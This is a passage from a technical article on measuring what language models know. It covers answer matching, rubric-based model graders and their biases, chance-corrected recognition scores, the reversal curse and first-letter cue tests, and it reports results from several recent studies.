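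Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The evaluator gives the model the question without answer options. A second model then receives the question, the first model's answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than the usual task of a model judge, which has to determine whether an answer is correct without a reference.

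The method was tested on answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. Scott's pi measured the method's agreement with the true verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Way of grading | Agreement with the true verdicts (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
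| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In ordinary multiple choice, 85 per cent of the errors were false passes, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it could not solve unaided. Judging each option separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50 per cent against 52), but the model often passed different problems under the two methods, so comparing only the averages would make them look equivalent.

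On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, people graded the free answers by comparing them with the reference. Small recent models used as graders agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with one another. The format also changed the ranking of the models tested. With free answers, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that their developers had optimised them for conversation. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact order matters less now than the fact that it changed with the format. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 per cent across the models, which shows that the test was further from solved than the multiple-choice scores had suggested.

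Answer matching requires a question with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the multiple-choice questions because removing the options left them too vague or with several good answers. The method suits the definition question from the previous section, which asks what statisticians call the effect, but not the question about why the reading scores changed, because a correct explanation has several parts and a model may give only some of them.

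### Giving the rubric to a model

Grading an explanation means deciding whether the answer states or implies each element. Comparing words is a poor way to do this. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained the reference answer rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of error from a question about influential film directors. Word matching misses Federico Fellini when the answer calls him "Il Maestro", and it credits Jean-Luc Godard when the answer mentions him only as an inspiration for someone else. The paper's method splits a long answer into self-contained statements and asks a model whether one or more of them entail each required fact.

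The grading prompt can specify how tolerant the grader should be. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, instructs the grader to score concepts rather than exact terms, so it accepts "smaller objects have proportionally more surface" for "surface-area-to-volume ratio". It also instructs the grader to give no credit where it would have to fill a gap in the reasoning. Under this second rule, an answer about the reading scores that says "regression to the mean" without explaining the mechanism earns no points for the mechanism, even if the grader knows it.

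A good reference answer may matter more for reliable grading than a detailed rubric. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used six inexpensive model configurations as judges to grade answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2 per cent. More expensive judges did no better. Lin then removed parts of the grading guidance for 12 of the questions. Reliability, the share of score variation that reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 per cent of full marks.

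For a name-free test, this means giving the grader a reference explanation in plain words along with the four elements. The elements are still useful despite Lin's result, because an official answer usually contains the same points as its rubric, and an evaluator needs the separate scores to see which part of the mechanism a model left out. The judges in the study also failed to distinguish the essays by quality, with or without a rubric. No human marked the answers, so Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good.

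Lin also checked the judges by having them grade two answer sheets whose correct scores were known. An empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99 per cent of full marks. A name-free test can use both checks and add a third, an answer that gives only the concept's name. If a grader gives that answer any marks for the mechanism, it needs fixing before use.

### Graders that react to length and wording

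Researchers have often reported that model judges prefer longer answers, but recent judges can mark padded answers down. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed judges pairs of correct answers to 500 questions in mathematics and science, with one answer in each pair clearer than the other. All the judges were instructed to ignore length. When redundant sentences were added to the less clear answer, the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the clearer one fell from 86 to 72 per cent, while the results for five judges from 2026 hardly changed. When the padding was in the clearer answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked that answer more often, but the median for the 2026 judges fell from 97 to 85 per cent.

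Rewriting the clearer answer in an emotional tone had a much larger effect, lowering the median for the 2026 judges from 97 to 30 per cent. The rewriting may also have made those answers less clear, and the judges in all these tests compared two answers, whereas a grader using a rubric scores one at a time. Still, a grader might mark down the answer about kids having a rotten day because it is chattier than a textbook.

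Other studies disagree about whether graders favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 graders on one well-known set of conversations, but cautions against generalising beyond that setting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three graders clearly preferred longer answers. It also offers a useful way to check any grader with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer adds words but no facts, and in the second, the shorter answer has lost some of its content. A sound grader scores the padded answer the same as the shorter one or slightly lower, and marks down the answer with missing content.

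A correlation between length and score does not by itself show that the grader favours long answers. Among answers to the same question, Lin found rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. The longer answers scored higher because they covered more of what the question required. One family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's, yet the two families' average scores were nearly equal, at 86.8 and 87.5 per cent.

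Technical vocabulary is a more serious concern, because a name-free test should give full credit to plain explanations. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, studied 116 answers by ninth-year pupils in Hamburg. The pupils explained why an astronaut in space cannot hear a colleague shouting until their helmets touch. An expert rated the physics from 0 to 2 and, separately, the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4. Eleven automatic scorers, including two language models that used the expert's scoring scheme, then rated the physics.

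All eleven scorers were more likely to underrate the physics when the language was weaker. Each one-point drop on the language scale was associated with 1.3 to 3.9 times higher odds of a score below the expert's, though the link was statistically significant for only five scorers. GPT-4.1 scored below the expert in 23.0 per cent of its gradings and above in 4.5 per cent. Feser and Tschisgale did not rewrite the answers, so they could not show that the language itself caused the low scores. They note that teachers have shown the same bias.

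Studies of scientific papers suggest something similar. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a model rewrite 504 conference submissions in more confident or more cautious language and gave both versions to six model reviewers. The reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. Whether the English sounded native had a smaller effect, which varied by reviewer. The cautious versions were unusually hesitant, with about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT tended to rate abstracts in a complex style more favourably than experts did, but this was only a correlation.

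A grader that scores answers higher for using technical terms could distort the comparison between questions that name a concept and questions that don't. When a question names regression to the mean, most answers will repeat the name. The grader will then score those answers higher, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model needed the name to find the explanation. To guard against this, the evaluator can replace the name with "this effect" in every answer before grading. The evaluator can also add or remove the term in some passing answers and check that the score stays the same. Grading each answer several times will not remove the bias, because averaging reduces only random variation.

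### What an omission shows

The rubric gives no points for an element the answer leaves out, even if the model knows it. The BeQu benchmark shows on a large scale how much such omissions can depend on a model's settings and habits of answering. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built it in *Beyond Questions* from 10,000 random Wikipedia subjects, such as people, places and events. The model receives the name of a subject and must list all the facts it knows about it, or return an empty list if it does not know the subject. BeQu therefore tests which facts a model lists when it has a name but no particular question.

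For each subject, Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and a model extracted an average of 110 reference facts from them. A judge model then scored the tested model's list of statements on precision, the share of its statements that the collected texts support, and recall, the share of the reference facts that it covers. The harmonic mean of the two, F1, is high only when both are high.

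The test covered 20 models on a sample of 500 subjects. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1, 0.452, with a precision of 64.0 per cent and a recall of 34.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 came second, with a precision of 84.4 per cent and a recall of 26.4 per cent. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8 per cent, but covered only 8.9 per cent of the reference facts. No model covered more than 35 per cent.

The models may still have stored some of the other 65 per cent or more. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2 per cent of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 30.6 per cent at its highest. It returned an empty list for 90 subjects at the lowest setting and for 15 at the highest. Its stored knowledge was the same at both settings, and Giordano and Razniewski attribute the gain mainly to the model asserting things more readily. The setting made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini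 3.1 Pro.

F1 also varied too much between successive versions of GPT for lost knowledge to be a likely explanation. On 200 subjects, it was 0.165 for GPT-5, 0.417 for GPT-5.1, 0.234 for GPT-5.2 and 0.443 for GPT-5.5, with most of the variation coming from recall. When the subject was a person, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list in 32 out of 100 cases, twice as many as for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training caused it to withhold information about people.

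The prompt and the judge also contributed to the omissions. The prompt included a note that five or ten facts might be enough for a little-known subject, far fewer than the 110 in the average reference list. Asking for more facts, however, raised GPT-5.4's recall only from 20.7 to 27.4 per cent. The judge was sometimes too literal. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections and length, but the judge gave it no credit for the reference fact that the Ramal is a branch line. In a check of 100 recall decisions, people agreed with the judge on 75 per cent.

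If a model's answer in BeQu omits a fact, this shows that a user who gave the same prompt at the same setting would not have received that fact. Finding out whether the model has stored it requires a direct question or a recognition test on that fact.

A model can also mention many things it doesn't know. The benchmark includes 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 produced 213 "facts" about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43. Similarly, if an evaluator asks a model to list everything that might have changed the reading scores and it offers 30 possible causes, the list will probably include luck, but also practice on the same test, which the story rules out. The rubric guards against part of this problem, because the word "luck" in a list explains nothing by itself. To catch the rest, the evaluator can count how many of the listed causes fit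 the story.

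## Comparing recall with recognition in a follow-up

When a model explains the tutored pupils' scores without mentioning chance, an evaluator can ask again with more information. If the model then answers correctly, it may have had the concept all along but failed to retrieve it from the first question. This evidence is weaker the more the follow-up reveals about the answer.

### Three ways to ask again

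| Follow-up | Example, after the story of the pupils | Success by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which of these four explanations best accounts for both changes? | 25 per cent |
| Yes or no | Would the 30 lowest scorers probably have moved closer to the school's average without tutors? | 50 per cent |
| Direct question naming the concept | How might regression to the mean explain both changes? | Close to zero |

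A forced choice can offer names, such as "regression to the mean" and "practice effect", or explanations in plain words. Names are quicker to write, but they let a model start from each name and check whether it fits the story, while the name-free question required the model to start from the story and work out the concept.

A yes-or-no question whose right answer is "yes" needs to be paired with one whose right answer is "no", because a model that always agrees would otherwise get full marks. The twin story provides the second question. In that story the school picks its pupils by lot, so without tutors they would probably not have moved up relative to the school's average.

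The direct question tests recall, since the model still has to produce the explanation. The model has little chance of guessing correctly, but the name cues it to the relevant concept.

The evaluator also has to choose whether to ask the second question in the same conversation or a new one. In the same conversation, the model's first answer is part of its input. If that answer credited the tutors, the model may pick the tutoring option because it matches, or switch because being asked again suggests the first answer was wrong. A new conversation that repeats the story avoids both effects, so it is the better default for measuring recognition. Continuing the same conversation can show whether a teacher would get the explanation by asking a follow-up question.

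It also helps to follow up on every question, including those the model answered correctly. An evaluator who retests only the failures will see some improvement from luck alone, through regression to the mean. A model that mentions chance in half its answers will fail half the questions at first, then pass half of those when retested.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

Suppose a model recognises the right option on a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. Its expected score is a = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

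k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, a raw score of 25 per cent becomes zero and a raw score of 70 per cent becomes 60. Here are invented results for 100 name-free questions, each with a four-option follow-up in a fresh conversation:

| | Picked the right option | Picked a wrong option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

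The model picked the right option on 42 of the 60 questions on which recall failed, or 70 per cent. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 36 questions, or 60 per cent. The model presumably guessed on the other 24, getting six right and 18 wrong.

The formula cannot show which six correct answers were lucky guesses. To check whether the model guessed on a particular question, the evaluator can repeat it with the options in a new order each time. A model that guesses at random has only a 0.4 per cent chance of picking the right option four times in a row. Repetition does not detect a model that always picks the longest option, for example.

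The formula also assumes that a model either recognises the answer or guesses blindly. A model that rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will score 50 per cent, which the formula converts to a recognition rate of 33 per cent.

Total scores for recall and recognition are a poor substitute for the full table. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on a specialist subject lowered a model's score on the open questions of TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 65.03 to 43.95 per cent. Its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. Recall seems to have fallen more than recognition, but the exams cover different facts, so their scores cannot show whether the model would still have recognised the TriviaQA answers it no longer produced.

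In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) adjust a model's score on yes-or-no questions by subtracting what it could get by always giving whichever answer is correct more often. If 10 per cent of the proposed answers are false, always saying "yes" scores 90 per cent, so only the part of the model's score above that baseline counts. If half are false, the baseline is 50 per cent.

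One of their examples concerns final scores in professional basketball games from around 2013. GPT-5.4 produced the right score for 50 per cent of the games, accepted the true score for 80 per cent and rejected a false one for 88 per cent. With equal numbers of true and false proposals, that is 84 per cent correct, or 34 points above the 50 per cent baseline. A stricter test would ask about both a true and a false score for each game. If the two answers are independent, the model would accept only the true score for about 70 per cent of games, both for 10 per cent, neither for 18 per cent and only the false one for 2 per cent. The false answers must also be plausible, since a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London".

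### When a fact counts as stored, and when as known

Calderon and colleagues used more than one test of each kind. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. They tested 13 models on these questions, with and without written reasoning.

One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two questions test whether the model has stored this fact by giving it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist. Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question is close to the article's wording and the other is in everyday language. The last four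 questions are multiple-choice versions of those four.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. It passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two storage tests, but as known only if it passed all four knowledge tests. A model that supplies Paterson's name after a text that doesn't contain it has probably stored the fact, even if it fails another question. But someone who can name the bassist only when the question follows Wikipedia's wording doesn't know the fact in the ordinary sense, so a single failure counts against knowledge. Calderon and colleagues tested storage without letting the model write out its reasoning, because it might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored.

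These standards can create a gap by themselves. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two questions 99 per cent of the time but all four only 66 per cent of the time, even though the questions are equally hard. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which makes this gap smaller.

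Crossing storage with knowledge gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each for three of the models.

| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with reasoning | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
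| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The "recall failure" and "recall with thinking" rows together cover the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. They add up to 25.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7 per cent for GPT-5. With written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58 per cent of these facts and GPT-5 recalled 64 per cent.

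The overall recovery range of 40 to 65 per cent applies only to models trained to reason before answering. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that reasoned only because it was prompted to, recovered 21 per cent. Larger Gemma models stored many more facts, with encoding failures falling from 85 per cent at one billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. But recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent, because the larger models could not recall many of the additional facts they stored.

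Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 per cent of those from the obscure ones. A failed answer about an obscure concept is therefore especially weak evidence that the model never learned it.

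Written reasoning might help a model retrieve a fact, let it work the fact out, or only make its answers more varied, so that one is occasionally right. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval. Models trained to reason were more consistently right when they reasoned, whereas variety alone would have produced only occasional right answers. Reasoning also recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts these models had not stored, and each question needed only one fact, which left little to work out. Prompting the larger Gemma models to reason step by step made at least one right answer more likely but made the answers less consistent, as one would expect from variety.

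Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall of share prices, basketball scores or lottery numbers in the Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 families. It also made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false answers. One possible reason for the lack of improvement in recall is that a model can arrive at a bassist's name by writing about the band's history, but it can write little that would lead it to a lottery number.

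### Reversed questions

The questions that give the bassist and ask for the band reverse the order of the Wikipedia text, and language models have a known weakness in recalling facts in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. When it had learned a fact with the name first and then saw the description, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

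They also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time. This produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when asked about her.

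Calderon and colleagues compared open answers with multiple choice on facts that a model had stored, and they conclude that models hold these associations in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. In open answers, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. In multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. With written reasoning, GPT-5's gap in open answers shrank from nine points to two.

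An earlier experiment suggests another explanation. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained small open models on the same kind of invented celebrities and then tested them with both open and four-option questions. These are the scores of one model, Llama 2 13B, when it had to give or pick the name that fitted a description:

| Order of the fact in training | Open question | Four options |
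|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.2 | 70.3 |
| Description, then name | 91.0 | 27.8 |

The top row shows the pattern Calderon and colleagues found, good recognition with poor recall. In the bottom row, the model could produce the name unaided but did little better than chance at picking it from four options.

Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to how models use names. When they told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, Llama 2 13B began that fact with a name in at least 89 per cent of cases. If it had learned a sentence that began with the name, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", it could start from her name in the options, recall the description and compare it with the question. If the sentence had begun with the description, the model could not recall the description from the name. For example, after learning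 that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", the model picked Xavier Pendleton from a list that included Hawthorne, and wrote that Pendleton was the composer.

A model could answer the reversed questions in WikiProfile the same way. The question about Paterson offers four bands as options, so a model can start from "Love and Money" and recall its bassist, following the order of the Wikipedia text. Picking the right band therefore shows that the model has stored something about the band, but not that it can recall the band from Paterson's name.

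Even a model that answers correctly in both directions may not be using a single stored fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models by methods that do let them answer reversed questions. These methods worked only if the model had been trained to predict the item that the reversed question asks for, and otherwise accuracy fell to zero. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse seemed to be stored separately, though the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between them.

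One reason to write the options for a name-free question as explanations is that a model that sees "regression to the mean" in a list can recall the textbook definition and check it against the reading scores. It is useful to know whether the model can do this, but a teacher who has only the scores would not give it the name.

### Recognising what was never fully learned

When a model fails to answer a question but then picks the right answer from a set of options, this suggests that it knows the fact but has trouble retrieving it, though it may have only half learned the fact. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition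 declined more gradually and levelled off higher. If such a model recognises an answer it cannot produce, a better question might not be enough, and the model may need more training on the fact.

The same models had trouble with facts that changed. After training on a new answer, they produced only the new one, but in yes-or-no questions they accepted both the old and the new. An evaluator who asked only about the old answer would have counted a "yes" as correct recognition, even though that answer was no longer true.

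Wrong options can also make recognition look better than it is. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked for the authors. They scored each answer by dividing the number of names in both the model's list and the real one by the number of names in either. For papers with at most two citations, the average score was 0.9 per cent. They then offered the model four complete author lists, one correct and three made up of random people from the same field. Its chance-corrected recognition of the same little-cited papers was 78.9 per cent.

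A random set of chemists may not look like a team, so the model might have picked the real team without connecting it to the paper. Zhong and colleagues therefore made the wrong lists harder to reject. Each wrong list kept the true first author and replaced one of the others with a real collaborator of the first author. For papers with a single author, the wrong options were three of that author's collaborators. Recognition of the least-cited papers fell to 52.8 per cent. Across the 8,342 papers of all citation levels on which recall had mostly failed, the model picked the right list 93.9 per cent of the time with random names and 76.9 per cent with collaborators. Corrected for chance, those figures are about 92 and 69 per cent.

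The harder lists may have introduced a new clue. If each wrong list replaces a different author, every true author still appears in most of the lists, while each substitute appears in only one. A model could then find the true list by choosing the one with the most repeated names, without using the title. Running the test without the title would show how much this clue helps. The gap between 0.9 and 52.8 per cent is too wide to dismiss, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o had stored the authors of half of these obscure papers.

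Questions about news that is only hours old show the effect of answer options more clearly, because a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots five-option questions about same-day BBC reports. They also asked one day's questions without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to between 70 and 71 per cent, depending on which of three models graded the answers. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice score to about 84 per cent and the average drop to about 13 points.

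The chatbots could search the web in that comparison, so the gap does not measure what they had stored. With search turned off, they still picked the right option for 51 to 61 per cent of the questions from the US and Canada service, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Correcting for chance turns this into 39 to 51 per cent "recognised", although the events happened after the models' training data ended. Some questions touched on older background that the models may have known. For the rest, general knowledge of the people and places in the news must have made some options look likelier than others. The corrected score therefore overstates how many of the tested facts the models had stored.

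### From facts to concepts

A reader could also answer the question about the pupils by elimination. Suppose the four options are that the tutors taught the weakest pupils well, that pupils remembered the questions from September, that everyone read better after a term at school, and that luck had made some September scores unusually high or low. The details of the story rule out the first three, so a careful reader could choose the right option even if they had never thought about luck in test scores.

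The twin story makes this harder. In it, the school picks 30 pupils by lot, and they score at the school's average in September and six points above it in December. The four options are the same except that "weakest" is removed from the wording, and the best answer is now that the tutors taught well. Choosing luck in one story and tutoring in the other requires understanding why it matters how the school chose its pupils. A model guessing at random would get both right about 6 per cent of the time.

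For a concept, the direct question is usually the more informative follow-up, because scoring the answer against the rubric shows which parts of the explanation the model can give once it has the name. Forced choice is better for testing whether the model can distinguish this explanation from competing ones.

An evaluator can also adapt the two standards from WikiProfile. A concept would count as stored if the model correctly explained it in answer to at least one question that named it. It would count as known if the model explained it for every story in a set that never named it, with stories set in schools, bakeries and hospitals. The evaluator should also report the score for each story, since passing all of them is a strict test.

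The percentages from these studies do not transfer to concepts, because a concept has no single source text whose opening could be used to test whether the model has stored it. The effect of direction may also vary between concepts. Textbooks introduce regression to the mean by name, but they also tell stories and then name what happened in them, so a model has probably seen both orders. If authors always name a rarer concept before explaining it, the results may be closer to those for the invented celebrities, and a model may explain the concept well when asked about it by name but never identify it from a description.

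## Giving part of the name after a failed answer

Xia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition of the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations alone, without consulting others, and asked for the word. The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The right answer was "unilateralism", which the model chose from four options in all four orders they tried. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", the model wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never wrote the word in another 20 samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

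Few of the results were this tidy, but the example shows the whole method. When the model fails, the evaluator gives it a small part of the answer, and the model has to produce the rest.

### Why a first letter is better evidence than a list

A list of options shows the model the whole word, so the model can pass by picking the option that best fits the definition. To measure how often this might happen, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a decoy, a real word that nearly fit the definition but that their judge model had rejected as an answer. Four models chose the decoy in 28 to 41 per cent of cases. With the right answer back in the list, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Inferring the answer from the definition could therefore explain much of the recognition, but not all of it.

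A first letter reveals much less. For most of the English words in the study, between several hundred and about 3,000 other words begin with the same letter, and the model has to write the right one itself. A correct answer after a cue could still have causes other than stored knowledge of the word, and each needs its own control.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
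| Matched retry | Repeats the question with the same number of samples and no cue | The model would have found the word on another try |
| Wrong cue | Gives the first letter of some other word | Any hint would have made the model change its answer |
| Invented word | Gives the first letter of a made-up word | The model builds a new string to fit the cue |
| Decoy | Gives the first letter of a real word that isn't the answer | The model offers any real word that starts that way and roughly fits |

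The matched retry is the most important of these because the test uses only questions a model has failed, and the model would get some of those right on a second attempt by luck.

### What the cue brought out

The main study used four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They failed all 21 attempts on 15 to 29 per cent of the English items and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones. This gap doesn't show that the models are that much worse at Chinese, because the Chinese set was harder by design and took its words from a Taiwanese dictionary but its frequency figures from mainland China.

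Larger models failed less often. Within the Qwen family, the English failure rate fell from 29 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 19 per cent at 72 billion. Training for reasoning also seems to help. In a wider comparison of 14 models, Qwen2.5-14B failed on 25 per cent of the English items, while a version trained further on reasoning failed on 12 per cent.

Xia and colleagues then sorted the failures with a four-option test. They counted a word as recognised if the model picked it in at least three of four orderings of the options, and as unrecognised if in at most one. Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

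The cue test covered all 5,178 failures that fell clearly into one group or the other, counting each pairing of a model and a word separately. The cued prompt contained one extra line, giving the first letter of an English word or the first character of a Chinese one. These are the percentages of failures in which the model then produced the right word:

| Second attempt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
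| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6 | 34.3 |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The correct cue raised the success rate by 50.3 percentage points over the matched retry in English and by 29.8 points in Chinese. It helped every model in both languages, by 14 to 55 points. Success meant that the word appeared in at least one of 20 samples, so the 61.6 per cent success rate is not the chance that a single cued answer will be right.

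The models did worse with a wrong letter than with no letter, because they tended to follow the letter they were given, which ruled out the right word. Comparing the correct letter only with a wrong one would therefore overstate how much the correct letter helps, so the matched retry is the better baseline.

An earlier version of the study used as its baseline a second attempt in which the model reasoned step by step without a cue. Five samples with reasoning recovered 34.8 per cent of the English failures, while five plain retries recovered 3.8 per cent. Reasoning alone raised recovery by about 31 percentage points in English, but only 6 in Chinese. A baseline that permits reasoning would therefore have hidden much of the cue's effect. The recovery is also evidence that the words were available to the model, since the instruction to reason reveals nothing about them.

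Ambiguous definitions can't explain the gain from giving the letter. The letter added 50.5 points for the English words that human annotators had confirmed as the only answer and 50.1 points for those they had not. If it had only helped the model choose the word the evaluator wanted from several suitable ones, it should have helped mainly with ambiguous definitions.

The cue also worked on words that the models had failed to recognise. In English, the models produced 49 per cent of these words after the cue, compared with 63 per cent of the words they had recognised. In Chinese, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent. Failure to recognise a word was therefore poor evidence that a model did not know it.

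### Invented words and decoys

Xia and colleagues ran the last two controls on four of the models. They gave the models the first letter or character of an invented word, then of a decoy, and compared the results with those for the right answers to the same definitions. The table shows how often each model produced the cued word.

| Word behind the cue | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 0 of 1,600 attempts | 1 of 1,596 attempts |
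| Decoy | 17 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Right answer | 63 per cent | 35 per cent |

The invented words are the weakest of the four controls, because nobody could guess an arbitrary string from its first letter and the prompt had asked for a real word. The result rules out models combining letters freely and matching the answer by chance, but this was never very likely.

The decoys are more informative because they show that a cue can bring out a word that is not the answer. The comparison in the table slightly favors the right answers, since some definitions had several acceptable answers and a decoy was always a single word. On definitions with only one acceptable answer, the models produced the right word about 2.5 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.8 times as often in Chinese. An evaluator who uses the cue test without decoys may count as successes some words that the model would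 have offered for any loosely suitable definition.

### Harder recognition tests and the Chinese result

When Xia and colleagues replaced all three wrong options with the words whose definitions overlapped most with the definition in the question, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words fell from 11.2 to 5.7 in English and from 4.9 to 3.2 in Chinese.

They then also required four of the models to define the word correctly when shown it. Using the harder options and requiring the definition lowered these models' ratios from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.66 in Chinese. The strictest count treated a word as unrecognised if it failed either requirement or if its recognition result was ambiguous. This lowered the ratios to 1.7 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, which means that most of the Chinese words counted as unrecognised.

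Part of the Chinese drop may come from the grading. The judge rejected 22 per cent of the definitions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for Chinese words it could name without help. Leaving that model out raises the ratio from 1.66 to 2.05, which is still low. These results weaken the claim that the models knew most of the Chinese words they couldn't name. They don't affect the 29.8-point gain from the cue in Chinese, which comes from comparing the same words with and without a cue.

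Choosing rarer words is not a good way to make recognition harder. Xia and colleagues tried rarer words twice in English, and the share of failed words that the models picked in all four orders rose from 84 per cent to 92 and then 94. The wrong options for a rare word tended to come from distant subjects, so a model could eliminate them without knowing the answer. Using wrong options closer to the answer worked much better.

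### Asking the model whether it knows the word

An evaluator might not need cues if models could correctly report when they know a word but can't retrieve it. Xia and colleagues gave models a definition and let them answer with the word, with "TOT" to report a feeling of knowing the word without being able to retrieve it, or with "DK" to report not knowing it.

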